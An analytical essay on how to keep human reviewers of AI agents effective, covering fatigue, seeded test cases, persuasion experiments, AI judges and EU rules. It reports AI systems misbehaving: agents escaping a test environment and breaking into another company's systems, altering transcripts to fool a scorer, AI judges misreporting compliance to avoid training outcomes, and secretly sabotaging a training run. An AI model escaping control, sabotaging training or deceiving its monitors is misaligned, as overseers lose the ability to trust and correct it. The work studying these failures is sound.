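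The first figure matters more than the second, even though together they look like strong evidence of fatigue. Even fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so breaks alone could not have fixed the problem. Most of these people seem never to have been reading closely. They were working in a test environment and had little to lose, so a safety researcher reading a suspicious transcript would presumably do much better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

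Reviewers become more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents on public software projects. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first stage to 42.4 percent in the last, while comments on the code fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient with everyone.

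Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because people who had learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as carefully. But the comment counts are inconclusive, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on, so better code would also produce fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They acknowledge that the rising approvals were reasonable if the code improved.

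The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The clinics used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues rely on this result. But the two groups of patients differed somewhat, and each period lasted only about three months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that seasonal variation or a different mix of cases could explain the drop.

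A later trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar tool. The doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before they used the tool and in 30.0 percent after they stopped using it. Thirteen doctors are too few to rule out a modest decline, but the trial is a good reason not to treat deskilling as established. The evidence that people stop reading what they approve is much stronger than the evidence that they lose the ability to judge it.

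### Recording a verdict first

Mitchell and colleagues collect about two dozen countermeasures and recommend that companies combine several. One is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's recommendation. This prevents anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, and leaves a record that an auditor can check.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the supporting experiment. In it, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Taken together, these three obstacles reduced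 but did not eliminate people's reliance on wrong suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

In a review queue, the reviewer would read the raw record of what an agent did and write down a verdict before seeing the automated monitor's score or the agent's explanation. This gives up much of the time that summarising tools save. The reviewer could still infer from a transcript's presence in the queue that something had flagged it, but a company could weaken that clue by mixing in some unflagged transcripts.

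### Caseloads, breaks and targets

Asking a person to check more can make the checking worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two automated guards that send risky actions to a human for approval. The human reads each request carefully when a guard sends five, but approves a malicious action without reading it carefully when it is one of hundreds. These results come from a model of how people tire, with no human participants, so they show why limiting requests could help but not what the limit should be.

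Hospital data suggest that companies should choose carefully which parts of a reviewer's workload to limit. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million computer alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. But clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

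If AI reviewers behave similarly, a cap on cases per week may do less good than removing duplicate flags and cutting the number of alerts attached to each case. But annual patient numbers are a poor measure of tiredness late in a shift, so the study doesn't show that daily limits are useless. Approval rates also vary with what people are asked to approve. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual commands but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the reviewer the whole unit at once, and reserving approvals for decisions that need human judgement.

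They also recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long tasks among several people, and rotation between different tasks. With any of these measures, the company must either hire more reviewers or accept that people will read less. A company that caps caseloads should therefore decide in advance which cases will go unread, rather than skip whichever ones end up in the backlog.

Output targets undo most of this protection. A reviewer whose manager counts completed reviews has a reason to approve, since approving is usually quicker than investigating and rarely starts an argument. Mitchell and colleagues would drop such targets and reward careful review, but managers cannot easily tell which reviews were careful. One way to find out is to plant known errors in the queue and check whether reviewers catch them.

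### Seeded test cases

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same kind of test for people who oversee AI agents, and suggest that missed cases should lead to a break, a rotation or retraining. These tests would also give AI companies the escalation figure that GovAI asked them to publish.

Suppose a sound reviewer catches 90 percent of planted cases and a degraded one catches 70 percent. A manager plants 20 cases and flags anyone who catches 14 or fewer for a closer look. If the cases are equally difficult and independent of one another, then by the binomial distribution this test would flag only about 58 percent of degraded reviewers, along with 1 percent of sound ones. With 40 cases and a cutoff of 31 or fewer, it would flag about 89 percent of degraded reviewers and still fewer than 2 percent of sound ones.

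If one person read 50 transcripts a week, the number Anthropic's researchers read between them, and one in ten was seeded, that person would take four weeks to read 20 seeded cases and eight weeks to read 40. A monthly score can reveal a reviewer whose judgement has been poor for weeks, but not one whose judgement is good each morning and poor by late afternoon. A company could look for that pattern by pooling all its reviewers' results and comparing them by time of day.

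With a 1 percent error rate, a sound reviewer who took the 20-case test every month would have about a one in eight chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is tolerable if a false alarm leads to a day off and a conversation, but not if it goes on the reviewer's permanent record.

The test also has limits that a larger sample would not fix. Staff can only plant the kinds of misconduct they have thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the plants. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. A little extra distrust may be welcome in people who review an AI system. The greater danger is that reviewers will assume a real case is a test because almost every alarming transcript they have seen was one. Reviewers should therefore have to escalate every case in the same way, and find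 out only afterwards which ones were planted.

### One organisation's rules

In 2026 the GPAI Policy Lab published *Protecting Cognitive Integrity*, the first version of its internal policy for protecting its staff's judgement, to invite criticism. Staff may not ask an AI system to make value judgements for them, such as whether to publish a note or who is right in a disagreement. They may not use AI at work to manage their emotions or relationships, or for metaphysical conversation. They must begin any reasoning task on their own, and the policy limits long solitary sessions on high-stakes topics.

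The policy lists warning signs for staff to watch for in themselves, including struggling to form a position without first consulting an AI system, feeling uncomfortable with uncertainty, and finding that the system always confirms their intuitions. Signs in the wider team include colleagues citing an AI system as an authority in meetings, or producing good written work while getting worse at defending it aloud. Anyone who notices a sign in themselves should stop using AI for that task, do it unaided, and tell a colleague or manager. Anyone who notices a sign in a colleague should mention it to them informally, and persistent problems should be raised at a team meeting.

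Several people who replied thought the rules went too far. One had asked Claude, with a friend's permission, to work out why a conversation between them kept going wrong, and found it helpful. Venting to an AI system might also help someone speak more constructively to a colleague later, especially if everyone on the team has a stake in the dispute. Repeatedly redrafting an argument after a model criticises it could improve the argument but easily exceed the time limit. Another person saw nothing wrong with using AI as an arbiter if both sides agree. Others supported the rules, including someone who writes all their own prose and code.

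The policy is based partly on the organisation's own expectations about future models and includes no results. Its author argues that too much caution would probably do less harm than too little. For AI reviewers, the sign about defending work aloud may be the most useful part, because a manager can easily check it by asking a reviewer to explain an approval without notes. Other rules would not transfer, because a tester may have to hold long, emotional or metaphysical conversations with a model so the company can learn how it behaves in them.

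### Whether people will adapt

One objection is that companies might be building permanent procedures around a temporary problem. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using an agent is much more demanding than using a search engine. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user must authorise each step of its plan as it unfolds. They add that people who use agents already report struggling to stay attentive, and that an early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

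The first answer is the strongest, and the third is plausible given how quickly models have improved. The second is weak, since self-reports and a study of essay writing reveal little about what reviewers will be like after five years of practice. The Norwegian trial also gives the objectors some support, because its doctors performed about as well without AI after using it for months.

But people do not always adapt in the direction the objection assumes. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking before it runs shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users adapted to constant requests for approval by getting rid of them. That may be sensible on a hobby project, but a reviewer whose job is to catch the rare bad action cannot do the job that way.

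### Monitoring the reviewers

Many of these measures involve monitoring employees. Besides seeding cases, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long each review takes, how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent, and whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a metric stops being reliable once people aim for it. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can keep a case open longer without examining it more carefully.

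A company could follow the example of the nuclear programme's no-fault suspension and use a reviewer's score to prompt rest or retraining, but not to decide pay or promotion.

The company must also keep data on reviewers' fatigue away from the monitored system. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could observe its user's behaviour and adjust how it engages, to avoid overloading them. Elsewhere they propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which would suggest that the agent was exploiting the fatigue. An agent that can tell when its reviewer is tired could use this to help the reviewer or to exploit them, so a separate tool should measure fatigue and report it to the reviewer and a manager.

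## The case that staffing rules are unneeded or not enough

Security specialists and attention researchers disagree about what goes wrong with reviewers, but both think a company can fix much of it by changing how it selects, schedules and checks them. Some critics doubt this because they think models influence reviewers so little that elaborate rules would do more harm than good. Others think a model able to win over its reviewers would get past any staffing rules, so companies should depend less on people.

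### Why sceptics see little danger

The public record supports the sceptics. The lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 lasted because nobody was looking, not because a model had persuaded a reviewer to ignore them. Much the same happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor that now reads its models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

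The record can miss cases where a model has won over its reviewer, though. The reviewer would approve the work, and the log would show an ordinary approval. The company would discover the problem only if harm came to light later and someone traced it back to that approval.

Sceptics can also point out that transcript readers never talk with the model, and that it would gain almost nothing by winning over one of 50,000 contractors. These points don't apply to testers and approvers, who have both contact with the model and influence.

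Some sceptics doubt that words have much power over anyone. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Few would disagree, but a reviewer is more likely to face months of plausible reports from a model that is usually right. Caplan is much less sceptical about that kind of influence. Earlier in the interview, he argued that a normal person who follows a biased news source for long enough will absorb the bias even after recognising it, because discounting every story takes too much effort. An engineer who reads one model's account of its own work every day is in a similar position.

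*AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) includes an interview with Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who thinks people worry too much about human gullibility. Mercier expects AI to do little to spread false beliefs, because persuasion is limited by people's attention and the internet already holds more articles than anyone will read. Changing people's minds on a big issue usually takes years of public argument, with family, friends and colleagues joining in. A message tailored to one person also tends not to spread, because it will not appeal to the people they repeat it to.

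Mercier was talking about mass misinformation, and said he knew little about language models. Part of his reasoning suggests that testers are unusually exposed to persuasion, because a company pays them to give a model their full attention. He also grants that a brilliant philosopher would persuade more readers by answering each one's objections in person, which a model can do in a long conversation. His point about tailored messages is more reassuring, because it suggests that a reviewer who is persuaded by a model's arguments may struggle to convince the next reviewer.

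The sceptics' best argument may be that assigning a second reader to one transcript leaves another unread. Suppose five of the week's 50 flagged transcripts record real misconduct, and a careful reader catches 80 percent of such cases. With one reader per transcript, the company catches four of the five. If it assigns two readers to each transcript without hiring anyone, it can cover only 25 transcripts, which will contain 2.5 cases of misconduct on average. Two readers who err independently will catch 96 percent of those, or 2.4. With a fixed staff and no way to rank the transcripts, adding a second reader always reduces the number of cases caught. Requiring two readers makes more sense when a company can tell which cases matter most and save the second reader for them.

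Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Some of the few people who can read transcripts well might change jobs rather than let an employer see their credit reports and mental health files, as the nuclear programme requires. Staff who must report one another's odd behaviour may stop sharing the half-formed doubts that a review team depends on. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them among AI reviewers. Caplan points out that a building code strict enough to prevent every collapse in an earthquake would make housing enormously expensive. An AI company likewise has to decide how many bad approvals it can tolerate, and the number should be far lower for releasing a model than for merging a routine code change.

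### Why other critics find the rules too weak

The opposite criticism is that staffing rules are not enough, because they can improve only the review of the small part of the record that people read. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from the July break-in. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 49 hours to read them.

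Reading transcripts without ever talking to a model may also be less safe than the sceptics suppose, because the model may have altered what the reader sees. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had looked into ways of altering their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

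A larger roster of reviewers would make things worse if a model were very persuasive. The plan for model whisperers assumes that influence is slow and does not spread between people. If a model instead had a 1 percent chance of winning over each reviewer, and anyone it won over could convince the others, the risk of it winning over the whole group would be 1 percent with one reviewer and about 40 percent with 50.

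Nobody knows whether such a model is possible. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* quotes Caplan's remark and mostly agrees with it, at least for ten common English words. The author is less confident about strings of arbitrary characters or five seconds of audio, because some inputs might affect the brain the way optical illusions affect vision. This is speculation. The essay also lists measures that would matter more if whisperers failed.

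### Less contact, or no release

Several of these measures restrict how people and the new model communicate. A weaker model could rephrase everything the new model writes before anyone reads it. It could also rephrase what staff write, so that the new model learns less about them. The company could restrict the new model's output to mathematical proofs, code and scientific text. It could also limit how often staff send messages and make them take an hour's break after each hour of conversation.

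Most of these measures take away something reviewers need. A tester cannot learn from paraphrases how a model behaves in a long emotional conversation, and a transcript reader often needs the exact wording. Restricting output to code still leaves room for influence, because programmers expect code to come with explanatory comments, and reviewers tend to go along with an agent's stated intent. Enforced breaks interfere less with the work and would help tired reviewers even if influence were not a concern.

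The essay's most drastic suggestions are to avoid training or deploying a model that might be dangerously persuasive. Either would work, but the company first has to recognise the danger. Scripted tests and weaker models can provide some of the evidence without exposing anyone to the model. A person must then weigh that evidence and decide, often against commercial pressure, and will probably want to hear from colleagues who have used the model. The essay also proposes that someone be able to withdraw a released model in under a minute. Caplan, too, takes comfort in off switches, and asks when people have ever built a machine they could not shut off. But a switch helps only if the person in charge of it is willing to use it, and a persuasive model could make that person less willing.

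### AI systems as substitute reviewers

Other AI systems could handle the volume of monitoring, since they do not get tired and can read nearly everything an agent does. Companies already use automated monitors to choose what human reviewers see. A more radical step would be to let AI systems make the final judgement as well.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges (models that grade other models' behaviour) report accurately when they dislike the consequences. The researchers used 18 transcripts in which a Claude model openly refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some of the instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others involved mass surveillance. Each judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers told each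 judge that its developer would use transcripts marked non-compliant to train such refusals out of future models.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. When the researchers kept the transcripts the same but reversed the consequence, so that those marked compliant would become the bad examples, its error rate fell to 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4 percent to 3.3 percent. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that they did not want to help train models to obey harmful orders.

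Stricter instructions, which defined any refusal as non-compliance, cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 percent, mostly because it declined to give a label. Adding an official option to abstain to the original instructions also helped. Even with it, several Claude judges gave wrong answers, at rates from 4.4 percent for Mythos Preview to 26.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Four models from other developers had error rates of 1.1 to 14.4 percent in the original test. But the researchers chose transcripts that touch on values Claude models tend to defend, and other topics might have led other models to give wrong answers.

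The judges in this experiment misreported open refusals. In 11 of 20 attempts at a separate simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a training run it objected to. Based on the two results, Lynch and colleagues warn that a judge that shared a saboteur's objection might not report the sabotage, leaving the people who rely on the judge unaware of it. They did not observe the two failures together.

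An AI judge can therefore have a conflict of interest, and some of the old staffing remedies apply to it. One is to withhold the purpose of the verdict from the judge. When the researchers left out the consequence of the verdict, Mythos Preview's error rate was 27.8 percent, although it could still detect that it was part of a training process. Another remedy is to use a judge from a different developer. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly recommends that in all autonomous systems, the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it.

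DeBardeleben also points out that companies would lose a deterrent if they replaced human reviewers with AI models. Personnel security relies partly on employees knowing that they could lose their jobs or professional standing if they misuse their authority. Engineers can retrain or restrict an AI system afterwards, but the threat of punishment does not deter it because it has no career to protect.

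People also correct AI judges. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage research. An AI judge flagged a small share of the runs, and human reviewers decided that every flag was a false alarm, mainly because the models had reasonably justified their actions. The institute thinks the models misunderstood the scenarios but says it cannot completely rule out sabotage. The reviewers were probably right, but they relied partly on the models' own explanations, and a more persuasive model could exploit that.

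Using people and AI together looks more promising. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave five models to a person working with an automated auditing agent. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. The test was small, and it was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

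However, the person has to read more than the verdict. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, an AI auditor wrote an accurate report of a model's refusal and then labelled the model compliant. A person could have spotted the mistake by reading the report, but not from the label alone.

Human and AI reviewers both depend mainly on what a model writes, which may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey's team at Anthropic builds tools that examine a model's internal activity directly, and the company already uses some of them in its monitors. But the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

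### Fixed rules

A company could instead take away the monitors' discretion, which a persuasive model might exploit. If any attempt to leave a test environment automatically ends the run, the agent's explanation makes no difference. Automatic rules like this work well when software can detect the forbidden action and an unnecessary stop does little harm.

But companies can write rules only for problems they can describe in advance. Developers design agents to work flexibly in many settings, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every possible failure, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It might loosen a numerical tolerance, add damping or remove a diagnostic check. Any of these could let the simulation finish while hiding evidence that the scientists need. Some of these changes are sensible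 in other simulations, so a blanket ban would block useful work, and someone who understands the physics has to decide.

Rules also need interpretation. Under the stricter instructions in the labelling experiment, one AI judge decided that the "operator" was Anthropic, and so concluded that a model that refused the user's order had obeyed. People can convince themselves of similar readings. Most organisations also allow exceptions to their rules, which makes whoever can grant one a target for persuasion. Fixed rules would reduce the number of reviewers who need protection, but probably not to zero.

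### What Article 14 requires

European law limits how far some companies can replace people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or similar control.

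Article 14 also contains a two-person rule. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as an image of a face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

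Even then, Article 14 will probably cover few reviewers at frontier AI companies, because using AI to write code in-house is not normally a high-risk use under the Act. The article also does not mention systems that try to influence their overseers. The psychological risk it names is over-reliance, and it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this risk, which is much less than attention researchers would ask for.

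### The questions that divide the three views

Security specialists, attention researchers and the critics of staffing rules disagree partly about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting for safety. But much of their disagreement depends on five factual questions:

1. Can an AI system persuade or deceive trained staff who know that it might try? If it almost never can, elaborate rules are a poor bargain. If it can do so within minutes, they are too weak.
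2. Does long contact with a model change a reviewer's judgement? If it does, the cause matters, because rest will help a tired reviewer but may do little for one who has grown attached to the model.
3. Do a second person and divided duties catch mistakes that one reviewer would miss, even when both people see the same material and trust each other?
4. Does moving staff between posts prevent enough attachment and habit to justify the loss of expertise?
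5. Will reviewers report that a model has tried to influence them, especially if they think its arguments were good?

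## Whether AI systems can persuade or deceive trained staff

Current AI models are better than skilled people at changing a stranger's mind in a text conversation. It is less clear how well they would do against a professional who expects them to try, because researchers have mostly tested persuasion on members of the public.

### AI against expert persuaders

The largest direct comparison of AI and expert human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Stanford and the London School of Economics. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

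In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral. The researchers measured how much more the persuaders shifted people's ratings than the neutral chat did.

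| Human persuaders | Who they were | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 staff of a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
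| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI average by more than chance could explain. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person, depending on the human group.

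In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than approving a doubtful model.

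When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new donation. This fading would hardly help an approver, who decides within minutes of reading what the model wrote. It might help when managers make a release decision weeks after a tester's last conversation, unless repeated contact sustains the effect.

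### Holding the AI to human speed

The second experiment produced the result most clearly useful for staffing. The returning debaters practised over two four-hour sessions against the AI that had beaten them. They saw how the researchers had instructed it, which of their own conversations had worked, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

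Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI had averaged 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The number of claims seems to explain much of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated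 to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

The AI's charm mattered less than its arguments and information. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. Over a single conversation, a company may therefore need to worry more about a reviewer reading too many plausible claims than about one growing fond of the model.

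These results seem to imply that companies should cap how much of a monitored system's own argument a reviewer reads before deciding. This is an inference, because the researchers slowed down a persuader in political chats, and none of their participants was reviewing anything. A cap would also reduce the effect without removing it. The slowed AI still moved people by nearly ten points, about as far as the coached champion debaters did, and few companies would want their reviewers exposed to that much influence on each code change.

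The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which of them mattered. If the AI won because people had no time to think of objections, someone who reads transcripts at their own pace may already be mostly protected. If it won because it made so many claims, a long written explanation could be just as persuasive as a fast conversation.

A cap would have to limit the agent's explanation but not the record of its actions, since a reviewer who sees less of the record is easier to mislead. One version would allow the agent a few reasons, each linked to the part of the log that supports it. Limiting reasons may work better than limiting words, because persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

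### People who expect to be persuaded

A reviewer differs from these participants in ways that should make persuasion harder. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. They earned about £12 an hour whatever they concluded, and nothing happened if they were wrong. A reviewer knows that the text comes from a model that may have goals of its own. The reviewer can also check claims against a log, ask a colleague or put off the decision.

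Other differences give the model an advantage. Most adults have some opinion about immigration or taxes before a chat begins, but an engineer may have none about an unfamiliar piece of code. The model may also have far more information than the reviewer about the work under review. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

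Labeling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. But such labels are a weak warning, because readers learn from them that an AI wrote the text but not that the AI might be trying to mislead them, how it might do so, or what they should check. Hackenburg and colleagues name the people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion by a misaligned model, but they did not test whether auditors resist it better than other people.

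Psychologists have proposed a stronger kind of warning called inoculation. A person is shown a weakened form of a misleading argument with its rebuttal, in the hope that they will recognise the full version later. A company could do this by showing new reviewers real examples of models persuading people to drop an objection. The role-play exercises that Ditz and colleagues recommend for oversight staff are similar. Neither method has been tested on people who review AI systems. The coaching result is a reason for caution, because eight hours of close study of the AI's methods barely improved the debaters' own persuasion, although learning to resist a technique may be easier than learning to use it.

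People interested in AI risk have argued about forewarned gatekeepers since 2002, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran two role-plays known as the AI-box experiment. In each, he played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer who had insisted they would never release it played the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours, and both volunteers let him out. Yudkowsky later said he had played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

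These games prove little, mainly because the players agreed never to publish the transcripts. Outsiders can't tell whether he won with an argument that would work on a real gatekeeper or one that only worked in the game, such as that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously. The volunteers gave up nothing of value by losing, and they had come forward because the question interested them. At most, the games show that someone who is confident of refusing may still give in, though the volunteers did refuse in the two games he lost.

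### Phishing and awareness training

Better evidence on people who have been warned comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Many employers warn their staff and then send fake phishing emails to see who clicks. In embedded training, a common method, anyone who falls for one of these emails immediately sees a short lesson.

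*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this method and the usual annual security course at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. The benefit was small, with an overall reduction in phishing rates of 1.7 percent according to Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short*. Mirian explained in KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025) that employees who had just taken the annual course were as likely to click as those who had taken it up to a year earlier.

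Over the whole trial, 56 percent of the staff clicked on at least one malicious link and more than a quarter failed at least twice, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*. A persistent attacker does not have to be very convincing to achieve this. If every employee had received ten emails and had about an 8 percent chance of falling for each one, about 56 percent would have fallen for at least one. A monitored system whose work reaches the same reviewer every day has far more than ten opportunities to influence that reviewer.

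On the same assumptions, though, only about 18 percent of employees would have failed twice or more. The actual figure was higher, so some people must be easier to fool than others, or perhaps they open more of their email. A company that wants to know which reviewers are susceptible might therefore learn more from realistic tests than from a personality questionnaire.

Training can even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, some of whom could read a lesson after falling for a simulated phishing email. Among those with access to the lesson, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 people without it. One possible reason is false confidence. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which included interviews with 25 employees, describes this kind of training as a potential source of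 misunderstanding and overconfidence.

Given these trials, AI companies should not count an annual course on manipulation as protection. The trials also cast doubt on Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to retrain reviewers who miss seeded test cases, because embedded phishing training uses much the same method. Seeded cases would still show a company what each reviewer misses. But a short lesson after each miss may not improve the next result, so a company that retrains reviewers should test them again before assuming that the training worked.

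Training may help reviewers more than it helps hospital staff, because reviewers judge a model's output as their main job and would use the training all day, while hospital staff open email between other tasks. But phishing training teaches people to spot messages that do not belong in their inbox, and a model's misleading explanations may look exactly like its honest ones.

AI has made it easier to tailor deception to individuals. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a tool that gathered information about each target, then wrote and sent a personal email without human help. Researchers are reluctant to try such attacks on unsuspecting people, so some ask volunteers to rate messages instead. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had one group rate AI-written phishing emails and another rate real phishing emails,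 with harmless emails mixed in. Such ratings show how suspicious a message looks to someone with time to study it, but not what a busy employee would do.

Whether a phishing email seems legitimate depends on more than the quality of the writing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) lists other factors: the facts in the message, the persuasion strategy, the apparent sender and their relationship to the reader, and whether the request fits the norms of the workplace. An outside attacker has to research all of this. An agent working inside an AI company may already have much of it from the code, documents and messages it handles, and its reviewers expect to hear from it.

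In 2024, human criminals used AI-generated likenesses of senior colleagues on a video call to trick a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup into paying out about $25 million. The employee apparently suspected the first message until the call seemed to confirm it. Company staff can reduce this risk by confirming unusual requests through a separate channel that the sender did not choose. A reviewer could use the same method to check an agent's claim that a manager has approved an exception.

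### An attempt on a software maintainer

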